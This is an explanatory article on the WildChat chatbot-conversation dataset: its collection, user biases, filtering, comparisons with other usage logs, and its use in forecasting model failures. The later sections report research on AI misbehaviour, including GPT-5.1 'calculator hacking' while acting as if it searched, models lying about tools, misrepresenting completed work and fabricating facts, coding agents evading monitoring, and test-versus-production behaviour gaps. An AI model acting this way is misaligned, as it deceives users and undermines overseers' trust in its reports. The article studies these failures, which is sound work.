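# WildChat: how representative it is, and what follows for training and testing models

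## How WildChat was collected and what its own records show

WildChat is a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chat models. Researchers at Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI (a nonprofit) and two other universities gathered it by offering free use of the models to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. They started in April 2023. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large release, WildChat-1M, which holds a little over a million conversations. A second release, WildChat-4.8M, continues through July 2025.

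Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have far larger records of real conversations with their products, but outsiders see almost none of them, so researchers turn to WildChat. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used 4.4 million WildChat replies as a sample of "everyday ChatGPT use" to measure whether slow answers put people off. The Washington Post reported that researchers consider the conversations "largely representative" of how people use chatbots, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots*. Zhao and colleagues claimed only that WildChat is closer to real use than earlier public datasets were. They also gave reasons why their users might be unusual, only some of which are based on measurements.

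WildChat is also used to train models. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers to prompts. In preference tuning, they show it two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for preference tuning, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one without using a separate model to score answers. WildChat is easier to use for SFT because nearly every record is already a prompt with a reply from an OpenAI model. For preference tuning, developers can take the prompts, but they usually have to produce and rank the competing answers themselves.

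### Two chatbots and two consent screens

Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service for small web applications. One passed messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4, both through OpenAI's paid API. Visitors needed no account, but before using either chatbot, they had to accept an agreement about how the researchers would collect, use, share and keep their data, then confirm in a pop-up that the data "may be published or shared".

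The server recorded one turn at a time, meaning one user message and the model's reply. Each request included the conversation so far, so the researchers could join turns by matching the earlier text. They also matched the IP address and the technical details that a browser sends, but relaxed the address condition when a user's address changed mid-conversation. This joined 2,713,695 turns into 1,054,528 conversations. The researchers held back 14,743 of these for WildBench, a benchmark that tests models on real users' requests, and released the other 1,039,785.

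Before release, the WildChat team ran software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details. They also looked up the country and state of each IP address, then hashed the address, replacing it with a scrambled code that is always the same for that address. The hashed IP address is the closest thing in WildChat to a user identity, but it is imprecise because one person can chat from home and from a library, and many people can share a network. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, merged addresses from the same state that had sent near-identical prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, dropped 3,099 addresses and their roughly 677,000 conversations from WildChat-4.8M because each address had too many conversations, countries, states or languages to look like one person. The 204,736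 users that Zhao and colleagues report for WildChat-1M are therefore a count of addresses.

### Who came, and how anyone knows

WildChat's users were self-selected, so the sample over-represents people who had a reason to use these chatbots. Zhao and colleagues name three likely causes of this bias: Hugging Face draws an audience from the IT world, people had shared links to the chatbots on Reddit, and anonymity may attract conversations that users would avoid on a site that requires registration.

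All three are plausible, but none was measured. Nobody asked visitors what they did for a living. Zhao and colleagues expected an IT audience to ask many coding questions, yet only 6.7% of opening prompts in their sample of English conversations were about coding. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports a higher figure, 18.4%, for WildChat-4.8M without its toxic conversations, but it counts every conversation in which the model wrote any code. Neither figure suggests that most visitors were programmers at work, though programmers may have come for other reasons, such as writing stories. Zhao and colleagues don't say how many visitors came from Reddit, and they support the point about anonymity by citing a discussion on the forum Hacker News. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, also suggests that the setup may encourage sensitive or disallowed tasks.

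The consent screens must also have affected who took part. People unwilling to have their conversations published presumably left, which would reduce the number of conversations about confidential work and private troubles, but the WildChat paper doesn't report how many visitors did so. Gupta and colleagues doubt that everyone read or fully understood the agreement. If they're right, the screens filtered out fewer people than one would expect, and the consent is also less meaningful.

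The records are most useful on geography. Of the addresses in WildChat-1M, 21.6% were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia, 10.0% in China and 4.6% in Hong Kong. A recent copy of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits Russia, China and Hong Kong. That list is newer than the data, but press reports from the time agree with it. During Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, Digital Trends named Russia and China among the countries that OpenAI itself had blocked, and Business Today's *Not just Italy, ChatGPT is unavailable in these countries as well* noted that Hong Kong was missing from the company's list. Hong Kong still had no official support in 2024, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*.

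Together, the three places where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT account for 30.2% of WildChat's addresses. The true share is probably higher. The published breakdown names only nine places, which cover about two thirds of the addresses, and the rest could include other unsupported countries. Someone in Moscow who had already set up a connection through Germany to use ChatGPT would also count as German. The free chatbot let people in unsupported places get around the block, because they connected to a page on Hugging Face and the researchers' server connected to OpenAI. ChatGPT's own logs would contain few of these people, at least under their real location.

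English accounts for 53% of turns in WildChat, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. In all, 68 languages each appear in more than 100 user prompts.

About 24% of the conversations in WildChat-1M used a GPT-4 model and the rest used GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the mix changed over time. The researchers suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 because they ran short of money, and from January 2024 it handled more conversations than the GPT-3.5 one. Comparing early WildChat with late WildChat therefore means comparing different models as well as different users. For example, the share of toxic replies was higher than the share of toxic user messages in April and May 2023, then fell sharply after June. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to an update that OpenAI made to its models on June 27, so it is weak evidence about whether users had changed.

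### How much of it is sexual, and how much is role-play

Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool and the open-source program Detoxify, over every turn. At least one of them flags 10.46% of user turns (the user's messages alone), and both flag 3.73%. Part of the gap may come from counting any Detoxify score above 0.1 as toxic, a low threshold that catches more toxic text but also more harmless text. The team checked by hand the messages that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic, but they give no error rate. The 10.46% figure is best read as a generous count, and it isn't comparable with figures from studies that use a stricter threshold.

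Most of the user turns flagged as toxic are sexual. OpenAI's tool flags 6.05% of user turns, and 88.51% of those are flagged for sexual content, or about 5.4% of all user turns. An appendix to the same paper puts this share at 5.93%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, roughly one user turn in eighteen is flagged as sexual.

That is a share of messages, not of people. One erotic role-play prompt, which users copied from the internet to get past the model's restrictions, occurs 3,903 times in WildChat-1M but comes from only 211 addresses, an average of more than 18 uses per address.

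Fiction is even more concentrated among heavy users. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to identify requests for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica, from the opening exchanges of 573,453 English conversations. On 300 conversations they had labelled by hand, the model was right in 97% of the cases it classed as fiction, and it found 94% of the fiction. It classed 34% of all the conversations as fiction and 10% as sexually explicit, though the second figure is probably low because the model missed about three in ten explicit cases in the hand-labelled set. When the researchers kept only one conversation per estimated user, fiction fell to 7.1%, which is much closer to what a typical visitor wanted.

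People sometimes cite a third number, from Zhao and colleagues, who put 61.9% of prompts in the category "assisting/creative writing". That figure comes from a sample of 1,000 conversations that an automatic classifier sorted by their first message. The category combines creative writing with other kinds of assistance, so it doesn't measure role-play. Willison reports in *What do people really ask chatbots* that Washington Post reporters sorted a random sample of 458 queries and put 21% under creative writing and role-play, 18% under homework and 7% under coding. The two groups sampled differently and used different categories, but the gap between 62% and 21% is too wide to be chance, and the broad label probably explains much of it.

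### Two releases and a toxicity filter

Both releases come in a full version and a standard version. The standard version leaves out every conversation that either classifier flagged.

| Release | Full version | Standard version | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 1,039,785 | 837,989 | 19% |
| WildChat-4.8M | about 4.74 million | 3,199,860 | about 32% |

The standard counts come from the appendix of *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a study that trained models to imitate WildChat's users. The study reports that the filter removed 1.54 million conversations from WildChat-4.8M, and the full count of about 4.74 million is based on that figure.

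WildChat-4.8M covers a wider range of models than WildChat-1M, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, according to Potts and Sudhof's *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026). In the user-simulator study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 90% of the standard version. The two releases are not independent samples, since the same study found, after removing duplicates, that 758,979 conversations in the standard WildChat-4.8M were already in WildChat-1M. About 67,000 of the older conversations had no match in the newer set, possibly because the latest version leaves out some users who asked for removal, as *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports. The later months also contain a lot of automated traffic, including more than 200,000 transcripts that Potts and Sudhof suspect came from a single online agent. Hicke and Tomlinson find that the people in the data resemble the most active users of Microsoft's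 Copilot.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* mentions only "the most recent version", but the rest of these WildChat-4.8M studies clearly used the standard version or worked from counts that match it. So it matters what the filter does besides removing offensive text.

Removing the conversations labeled toxic mostly removes fiction. In Gupta and colleagues' English data, 94,870 conversations are labeled toxic, and 67,744 of those are fiction. Deleting them all would remove 35% of the fiction but only 7% of everything else, lowering fiction's share from 34% to about 27%. A researcher who used only the standard version would underestimate how much fiction these users wrote with chatbots and would see far less of the erotica.

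The filter also affects languages unevenly, removing about 17% of the English conversations in WildChat-1M and about 23% of the rest (calculated by subtraction). People writing in other languages may have sent more explicit material, or the classifiers may make more mistakes outside English, but we can't tell which from the counts.

Long conversations are also more likely to be removed, since one flagged turn removes the whole conversation. If 10% of turns were flagged at random, a one-turn conversation would have a 10% chance of removal and a ten-turn conversation would have a 65% chance. Real flags cluster in particular conversations, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it.

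The filter misses some explicit and toxic content. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* annotated story requests from WildChat and still found erotic and explicit content to be prevalent. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a second round of cleaning on the standard version of WildChat-4.8M, which deleted the conversations that still contained toxic strings. Those strings included the names of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, in order to remove the output of one prolific user.

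## How WildChat differs from other records of chatbot use

Researchers can compare WildChat with four other logs of chatbot use to find out how unusual its users are. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a public set of one million conversations from a website where people try out and compare chat models. The other three logs are private, but researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published statistics on how people used Claude, ChatGPT and Bing Copilot.

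| Log | Who is in it | Period | Unit | Main contrast with WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a model demo and a model-comparison site | April–August 2023 | Conversations and turns | More tests of the models, more English, fewer messages flagged as toxic |
| Claude.ai | Free and Pro users | October 2024 | Conversations, sorted by task | Similar share of coding, no comparable block of image prompts |
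| ChatGPT | Adults on consumer plans | May 2024–July 2025 | Messages, sorted by topic | Less programming, very little role-play |
| Bing Copilot | People using the English interface | April–September 2024 | Conversations, partly averaged by user | More looking up of facts, less programming and creative writing |

### People who come to test models

LMSYS-Chat-1M is the log most like WildChat, since anyone can download it and it comes from visitors to free websites. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), its conversations come from a demonstration of a model called Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from different models. The log covers 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses.

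People who open a comparison site often want to see what the models can do. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, sorted WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M by task and found that LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that explicitly tested the models' abilities and limits.

About 78% of LMSYS-Chat-1M is in English, compared with 53% of WildChat. Zhao and colleagues also report that OpenAI's moderation tool flags 3.08% of user turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat, but the LMSYS figure is based on a sample of 1,000 conversations. At roughly two user turns per conversation, the sample contains only about 60 flagged messages. Explicit messages tend to cluster in a few role-plays, so a different thousand conversations could have given a noticeably different rate. WildChat probably contains more flagged material, but the twofold difference is a rough estimate.

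Comparing the two datasets cannot establish whether either is typical. Both sites attracted people looking for free access to models in 2023, and the comparison would not reveal any bias the datasets share.

### Claude users and the Midjourney prompts

Claude.ai is a better test because it is an ordinary consumer product. Anthropic studied it with Clio, a system that groups conversations without people reading the raw text. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then represents each summary's meaning as a list of numbers and groups summaries whose numbers are similar. A model titles the groups and sorts them into broader categories. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it recovered the right category 94% of the time.

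In the sample of one million Claude.ai conversations, building web and mobile apps was the largest category, at over 10%. Coding as a whole made up 15–25% of conversations in Claude.ai and in both public datasets. By that measure, WildChat doesn't have an unusual amount of programming compared with Claude.ai.

WildChat has an unusual number of requests for image prompts. Many users asked the chatbot to write text descriptions for Midjourney, a program that turns them into pictures. A single template that tells the model to act as a Midjourney prompt generator accounts for 145,547 conversations in the standard version of WildChat-4.8M, or 4.55%, according to Hicke and Tomlinson. The template is common enough to distort any count of "creative" use, because different classifiers will label these conversations differently, as creative writing, image-making or tool use.

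Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, so it misses rare uses and anything that only one prolific person does, while WildChat keeps both. The Claude.ai sample also left out business customers and everyone who reached Claude through the API, so it probably understates how much of Claude's use was professional.

Anthropic has since found a practical problem with using WildChat as a stand-in for Claude conversations. In a pilot (Anthropic, 2026), three outside research groups used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, to study roughly 250,000 Claude.ai or Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. The groups couldn't read the conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic says this is because WildChat "skews toward casual and creative use". It doesn't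 report how many questions failed. The age of the data may also have contributed, since WildChat ends in July 2025.

In the pilot's early results, a Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Nobody has published the same counts for WildChat.

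### ChatGPT, then and now

WildChat's models came from OpenAI, so people most often want it to represent ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) automatically classified a sample of ChatGPT messages. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, gives the sample as 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, all by logged-in adults on consumer plans.

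United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages over the study period. Programming accounted for 4.2%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. The Washington Post put coding at 7% of WildChat, and creative writing and role-play at 21%.

These figures are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's "writing" category includes emails, translation, summaries and editing as well as fiction, while role-play falls under "self-expression". OpenAI has no label for sexual content, so an erotic story could count as fiction or as role-play. OpenAI also counts messages, whereas most WildChat studies count conversations, and a long role-play is one conversation but may contain fifty messages.

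The two datasets are also less independent than they look. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* explains that its researchers didn't read users' messages, so they checked their classifiers against human judgments on WildChat. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* says this check used 149 conversations and criticizes how often the human labellers disagreed with one another. If ChatGPT's messages differ from WildChat's, the check may overstate or understate the classifiers' accuracy on the ChatGPT messages.

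Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, got around the mismatch in categories by applying OpenAI's classifiers to 37,845 Australian conversations in WildChat-4.8M. They compared the results with OpenAI Signals, the usage statistics that the company now publishes regularly:

- Work made up 61.1% of the Australian conversations, against 37.3% of ChatGPT messages worldwide.
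- Requests to produce something, such as a text or some code, made up 74.8%, against 39.8%.
- Practical guidance, meaning how-to advice, tutoring and the like, made up only 14.7%, against 28.8%.

Some of this difference is specific to Australia. In smaller samples from other countries, the share of work ranged from 40.9% for Britain to 83.8% for China, so WildChat's overall figure depends heavily on where its visitors came from. Ma and colleagues also count academic activity as work, while OpenAI has a separate category for school.

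The date of the data matters at least as much. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, used the latest Signals release, which covers a million messages a month, and found that work fell from 51.6% of messages in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Work makes up 51.0% of the American sample from WildChat, almost the same as its share across ChatGPT as a whole in July 2024. WildChat may have been closer to ChatGPT when most of its data was new than it is today.

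Other shares have moved just as far. Between July 2024 and September 2026, writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%, and technical help (programming, maths and data analysis) fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Practical guidance is now the largest topic, at 28.1%, and requests involving images and other media have risen from 2.0% to 8.8%. OpenAI revised the earlier months for this release, so the series doesn't match the 2025 study exactly, as Rijo notes in a second article, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*.

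Technical help may have fallen partly because programmers moved to other tools. OpenAI says its *Signals individual data* (2026) probably understates business and technical use because it excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent.

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). That is close to WildChat's share, where 47% of turns are not in English. But the leading languages after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic on ChatGPT, and Chinese and Russian in WildChat. Testing a model on WildChat therefore covers plenty of non-English use, but much of it is in languages that are less common on ChatGPT.

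### Bing Copilot and the heavy users

Hicke and Tomlinson made the most direct comparison. They used the same classifiers to sort WildChat-4.8M and Microsoft's logs by nine intents (what the user wanted done) and thirty subjects. They also had records of 11,905 Copilot users over time, whom they divided into low (1–10 days active), middle (11–25 days) and high (26 or more days) activity groups.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much two groups of users differ. Each group is described by a list of shares, such as the percentage of its conversations about programming or travel. The calculation averages the two lists category by category, measures how far each list is from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. A category with shares p and q, and average m, contributes ½ p ln(p/m) + ½ q ln(q/m), and the divergence is the sum over all categories.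 It ranges from 0 for identical lists to a maximum for lists with no categories in common.

WildChat differed more from low-activity Copilot users (0.34 on intent and 0.28 on subject) than from high-activity ones (0.26 and 0.19). These scores appear to be square roots of the divergence, a common variant whose maximum is about 0.83. The published subject shares for low-activity users of the two services give a divergence of about 0.08, whose square root, 0.29, is close to the reported 0.28. Taking the square root doesn't change the ranking, so WildChat's users still look most like Copilot's high-activity users, though the two groups differ.

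Giving WildChat's frequent users less weight would probably reduce this skew only a little. Among low-activity WildChat users, programming makes up 14.5% of conversations and creative writing 21.6%, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among low-activity Copilot users. High-activity WildChat users do less creative writing than low-activity ones, at about 15%, so giving them less weight would move that share further from Copilot's. The skew also remained after Hicke and Tomlinson's filter for shared addresses had dropped every address with more than 161 conversations.

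Reweighting works for some purposes. When Gupta and colleagues kept one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell sharply. That result is hard to compare with the one for "creative writing and editing", which is a broader category than fiction and may include many of the Midjourney prompts. Prolific writers account for much of the fiction, but the occasional visitors were unusual too.

Weighting also can't make up for requests that WildChat lacks. Travel and shopping each make up 0.6% of conversations among low-activity WildChat users. Researchers could match Copilot's shares by counting each of those conversations several times, but they would be repeating the requests of a small and possibly unusual group of people.

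Frequent users are also hard to identify in WildChat. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts over 2.6 million users in the full WildChat-4.8M, nearly 95% of whom had a single conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations spread over 90 days or more. These counts don't necessarily contradict Hicke and Tomlinson's claim that power users dominate WildChat, because that claim is about how people behave, and someone can visit this site once and use other chatbots every day. Some of the apparent one-time visitors are probably also regulars whose IP address changed. Hicke and Tomlinson accept that this may explain why their activity groups differ so little in WildChat. It doesn't affect the gap between WildChat as a whole and Copilot.

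A more serious objection is that Bing Copilot is tied to a search engine. At the start of the study period, 62.4% of Copilot tasks were simple fact look-ups, and another 5.3% were attempts to reach a website. By the end, look-ups had fallen to 49.2%. In WildChat they fell from 32.2% to 16.6%, and almost nobody tried to reach a website. Copilot's occasional users may mostly be people searching the web, while its frequent users may be those who treat it as a chatbot. If so, WildChat resembles the frequent users partly because they resemble chatbot users in general.

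Programming, maths and data analysis make up 18.4% of conversations among WildChat's low-activity users and 9.6% among Copilot's. Technical help made up 13.5% of ChatGPT use in July 2024, about halfway between the two. This is only a rough check because the categories and units differ. It suggests that WildChat overrepresented technical use, but by less than the comparison with Copilot implies.

The Copilot sample is also limited to the English interface and to people who hadn't used the service in the first three months of 2024. WildChat has large Chinese and Russian groups, and many of its users arrived in 2023. Some of the measured distance must come from those differences.

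### Automated traffic after September 2024

Hicke and Tomlinson based their main comparison on WildChat conversations from before September 2024 because much of the later traffic doesn't look like people chatting. They call a conversation "templated" if its first 500 characters also open at least 99 others. By that definition, conversations from 774 templates make up 39% of the standard WildChat-4.8M. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, sets up a chatbot persona for group chats in the game Blockman Go. Others are for screening job advertisements, translating recipe ingredients or generating synthetic training data. The people sending these templates were apparently using the chatbot as a free API.

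Nine of the ten most common templates are concentrated in bursts after the cutoff, the exception being the Midjourney template. Removing templated conversations shrinks the later spikes in traffic by more than half, but an abnormal number of conversations and addresses remains, so the definition probably misses some automated use. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* uses a stricter filter, based on frequently repeated seven-word sequences, that cut 1,016,665 English conversations to 247,830. It probably also removed some conversations by real people who had copied popular prompts.

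Automated traffic can look like a change in human behaviour. Ma and colleagues found that self-expression in their Australian data rose from under 10% for most of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025, and they suggest that people were becoming more comfortable with personal conversations. But they used every conversation with an Australian location and don't describe filtering out templates. The greetings and small talk in their data averaged 1.05 turns per conversation, which is what a program sending one message at a time would produce. Automated group-chat messages could explain much of the rise, though nobody has checked how many of them came from Australian addresses.

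### Why researchers still use it

Gupta and colleagues concede that WildChat isn't representative but call it "likely the best public dataset that exists". Zhu and colleagues chose it as the most suitable log for studying how users' habits form, partly because LMSYS-Chat-1M has less information about who sent each message. The companies' statistics cover far more people, but outsiders can't check them. *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, by Guo, quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel: "There is no independent source to corroborate it". Anyone who doubts a WildChat category can read the conversations in it, which is how Hicke and Tomlinson found the templates.

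The defence of WildChat is strongest for studies that need the text itself, such as research on how people phrase requests or react to mistakes. But *Bowling with ChatGPT* suggests that people may have behaved differently because they knew their conversations would become public. It uses ChatGPT histories that users had requested under European data protection law, which avoids that problem but gives a much smaller sample.

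Some recent studies acknowledge these limits. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) combines American English conversations from WildChat with ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats. It warns that any contrast between the two reflects a mix of differences in collection, geography and model versions. Ma and colleagues say that their comparisons are descriptive and don't represent Australians as a whole.

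Other papers claim more than the data support. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) introduces WildChat as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI", with no caveat in that passage about who the users were. The study then removes explicit and adversarial conversations and samples 100,000 of the remaining English ones. The failure patterns it reports may well occur elsewhere, but it measured their frequencies only in English-language conversations on two free chatbots from April 2023 through April 2024.

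## Whether WildChat can predict how models fail in real use

An unrepresentative sample can still be good enough for testing. If a model invents facts about as often for WildChat's users as for ChatGPT's, it matters less that WildChat's users write more fiction. OpenAI can check this directly because it has the private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders with only WildChat could estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT.

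### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Take a real conversation, keep everything up to one of the user's messages, and discard the reply that followed.
2. Have the model under test write a new reply, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
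3. Have another model grade the reply for each type of failure, and calculate how often each type occurs.
4. After release, run the same grader on the model's real conversations (its production traffic) and compare the two rates.

OpenAI normally starts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat-1M instead, which is two to three years older than the traffic they wanted to predict.

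A model could behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, and using real conversations also makes this harder to tell. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The simulations started from OpenAI's traffic, so the result may not carry over to WildChat, whose conversations are older and public.

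Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and regenerated the last reply in each with five models: o3 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 types of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other eight were forms of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool returned. The production rates came from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

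With 100,000 replies, a failure that occurs three times per 100,000 has a 95% chance of turning up at least once. Much rarer failures usually won't turn up. The test also covers only one new reply per conversation, since GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote all the earlier ones. It can't show problems that build up over several of the new model's own replies, though Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated more turns.

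### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller. An error of 2 means the predicted rate was half or double the actual rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent traffic. Sheahan and Carroll describe WildChat's average error as roughly threefold.

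Individual forecasts were often further off. Across all five models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. A forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 replies is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

The correlation between forecast and production rates was 0.65 for WildChat and 0.91 for OpenAI's own traffic, though the two figures cover slightly different sets of models. Part of any such correlation comes from the fact that some failures are far more common than others in every model, so a method could rank failures correctly without revealing anything about a particular model. Williams and colleagues report that in GPT-5.4's production traffic, the grader found fabricated facts in 322 replies per 100,000 and unsafe answers about self-harm in about 4.

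Comparing models within a single category of failure is a harder test. For each category, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their WildChat failure rates and again by their production rates. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the three-model analysis, the model with the lower failure rate on WildChat also had the lower rate in production 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

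Testing on WildChat prompts also revealed a failure that did not exist when people wrote the conversations. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search, a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The behavior occurred at similar rates on WildChat prompts and in production.

This precision is enough to separate common failures from rare ones and to decide which deserve a closer look. But a forecast can certify that a failure's rate stays below a limit only if the forecast is less than a tenth of that limit. The forecasts are also too coarse for most comparisons between successive releases. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in the rates of disallowed content between successive GPT-5 models. Fourteen were smaller than 1.5-fold, and only one was larger than elevenfold.

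A simple alternative to using WildChat is to assume that a new model will fail as often as the last one did. For the production rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, this assumption is off by about twofold on average, slightly better than WildChat's average error over three models. Even simulations based on OpenAI's own traffic did not beat it overall for GPT-5.4, though they were usually more accurate in categories where rates had changed by at least 1.5-fold. So if a company publishes its previous model's production rates, WildChat adds little to a forecast of the next model's ordinary failures. WildChat is more useful for models whose makers publish no such rates, but nobody has been able to check its accuracy on those.

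### Failures that involve tools and long tasks

WildChat did worst on six of the misalignment categories, which Sheahan and Carroll consider the most closely tied to agentic use, where a model works through many steps with tools. These are:

- misrepresenting whether work is complete
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- concealing uncertainty
- calculator hacking

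Sheahan and Carroll report that raw errors in these six categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest.

The 37-fold gap is hard to reconcile with their other results. They give an average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agentic ones. Since no error can be below 1, a 37-fold gap means the agentic categories averaged at least 37, so the average for all eight could not be 3.6 if both figures were ordinary averages. A few very large errors probably account for most of the 37-fold figure, while the 3.6 may come from a calculation that gives extreme values less weight. The spread of the forecasts fits this explanation, since 19 categories and five models make about 95 forecasts, and only about five of those can have missed by more than a factor of 11. So although the worst agentic forecasts were useless, the typical one was much better than the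 37-fold figure suggests.

"Agentic" is also a loose label for this group, since a model can invent a fact or hide its uncertainty in a single reply to a simple question. WildChat is least reliable for this group, which includes the four most common failures that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4's real use: fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty and lies about tools. Each appeared in more than 200 replies per 100,000.

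The conversations explain much of this. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People were typing into a plain chat window in 2023 and early 2024, so they rarely set up jobs in which a model edits files, runs tests and reports back. The new model may have a browser, but it doesn't need one to answer a greeting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well models explain their own behaviour, addressed the same gap by adding transcripts with tool use or system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) from three other datasets. These transcripts made up 8.7% of its final pool.

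Some of the error probably doesn't come from WildChat. A forecast based on OpenAI's own traffic predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. WildChat forecasts may have a similar problem, which newer conversations alone wouldn't fix.

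For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave that model the original session and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one did no better than chance. This method needed about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees, and WildChat has no equivalent data.

Public records of agents at work do exist. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own use. Around 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and around 2% contained severe cases of overstating success. Such data could fill the gap in WildChat, but someone would first have to compare it with a company's private logs, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

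Skipping that comparison would be risky, because tests can make agents look worse than they are as well as better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they tested did worse in safety evaluations than in similar production situations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed its success rate substantially.

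### Fifteen models and the agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies, because companies cannot share private conversations. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. The companies have different rules about what a model may write, so GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned without using a fixed list of failures.

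They then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. In such audits, one model tries to draw the target model into misbehaving in an invented scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and a second model judges the result (Leike, 2026). In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls this "very imperfect" but the best measure of alignment available.

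For the 11 models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.973, and both methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll took the Petri scores from a chart in Leike's article and had to infer some of the models' names from their release dates.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement, and don't know which is right. The first is that ordinary conversations reveal a model's general tendency to behave well or badly, which also shows up in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. The second is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on common faults, such as hallucinating or giving in to a user too easily. In that case, both methods measure general quality, and their agreement is weak evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour.

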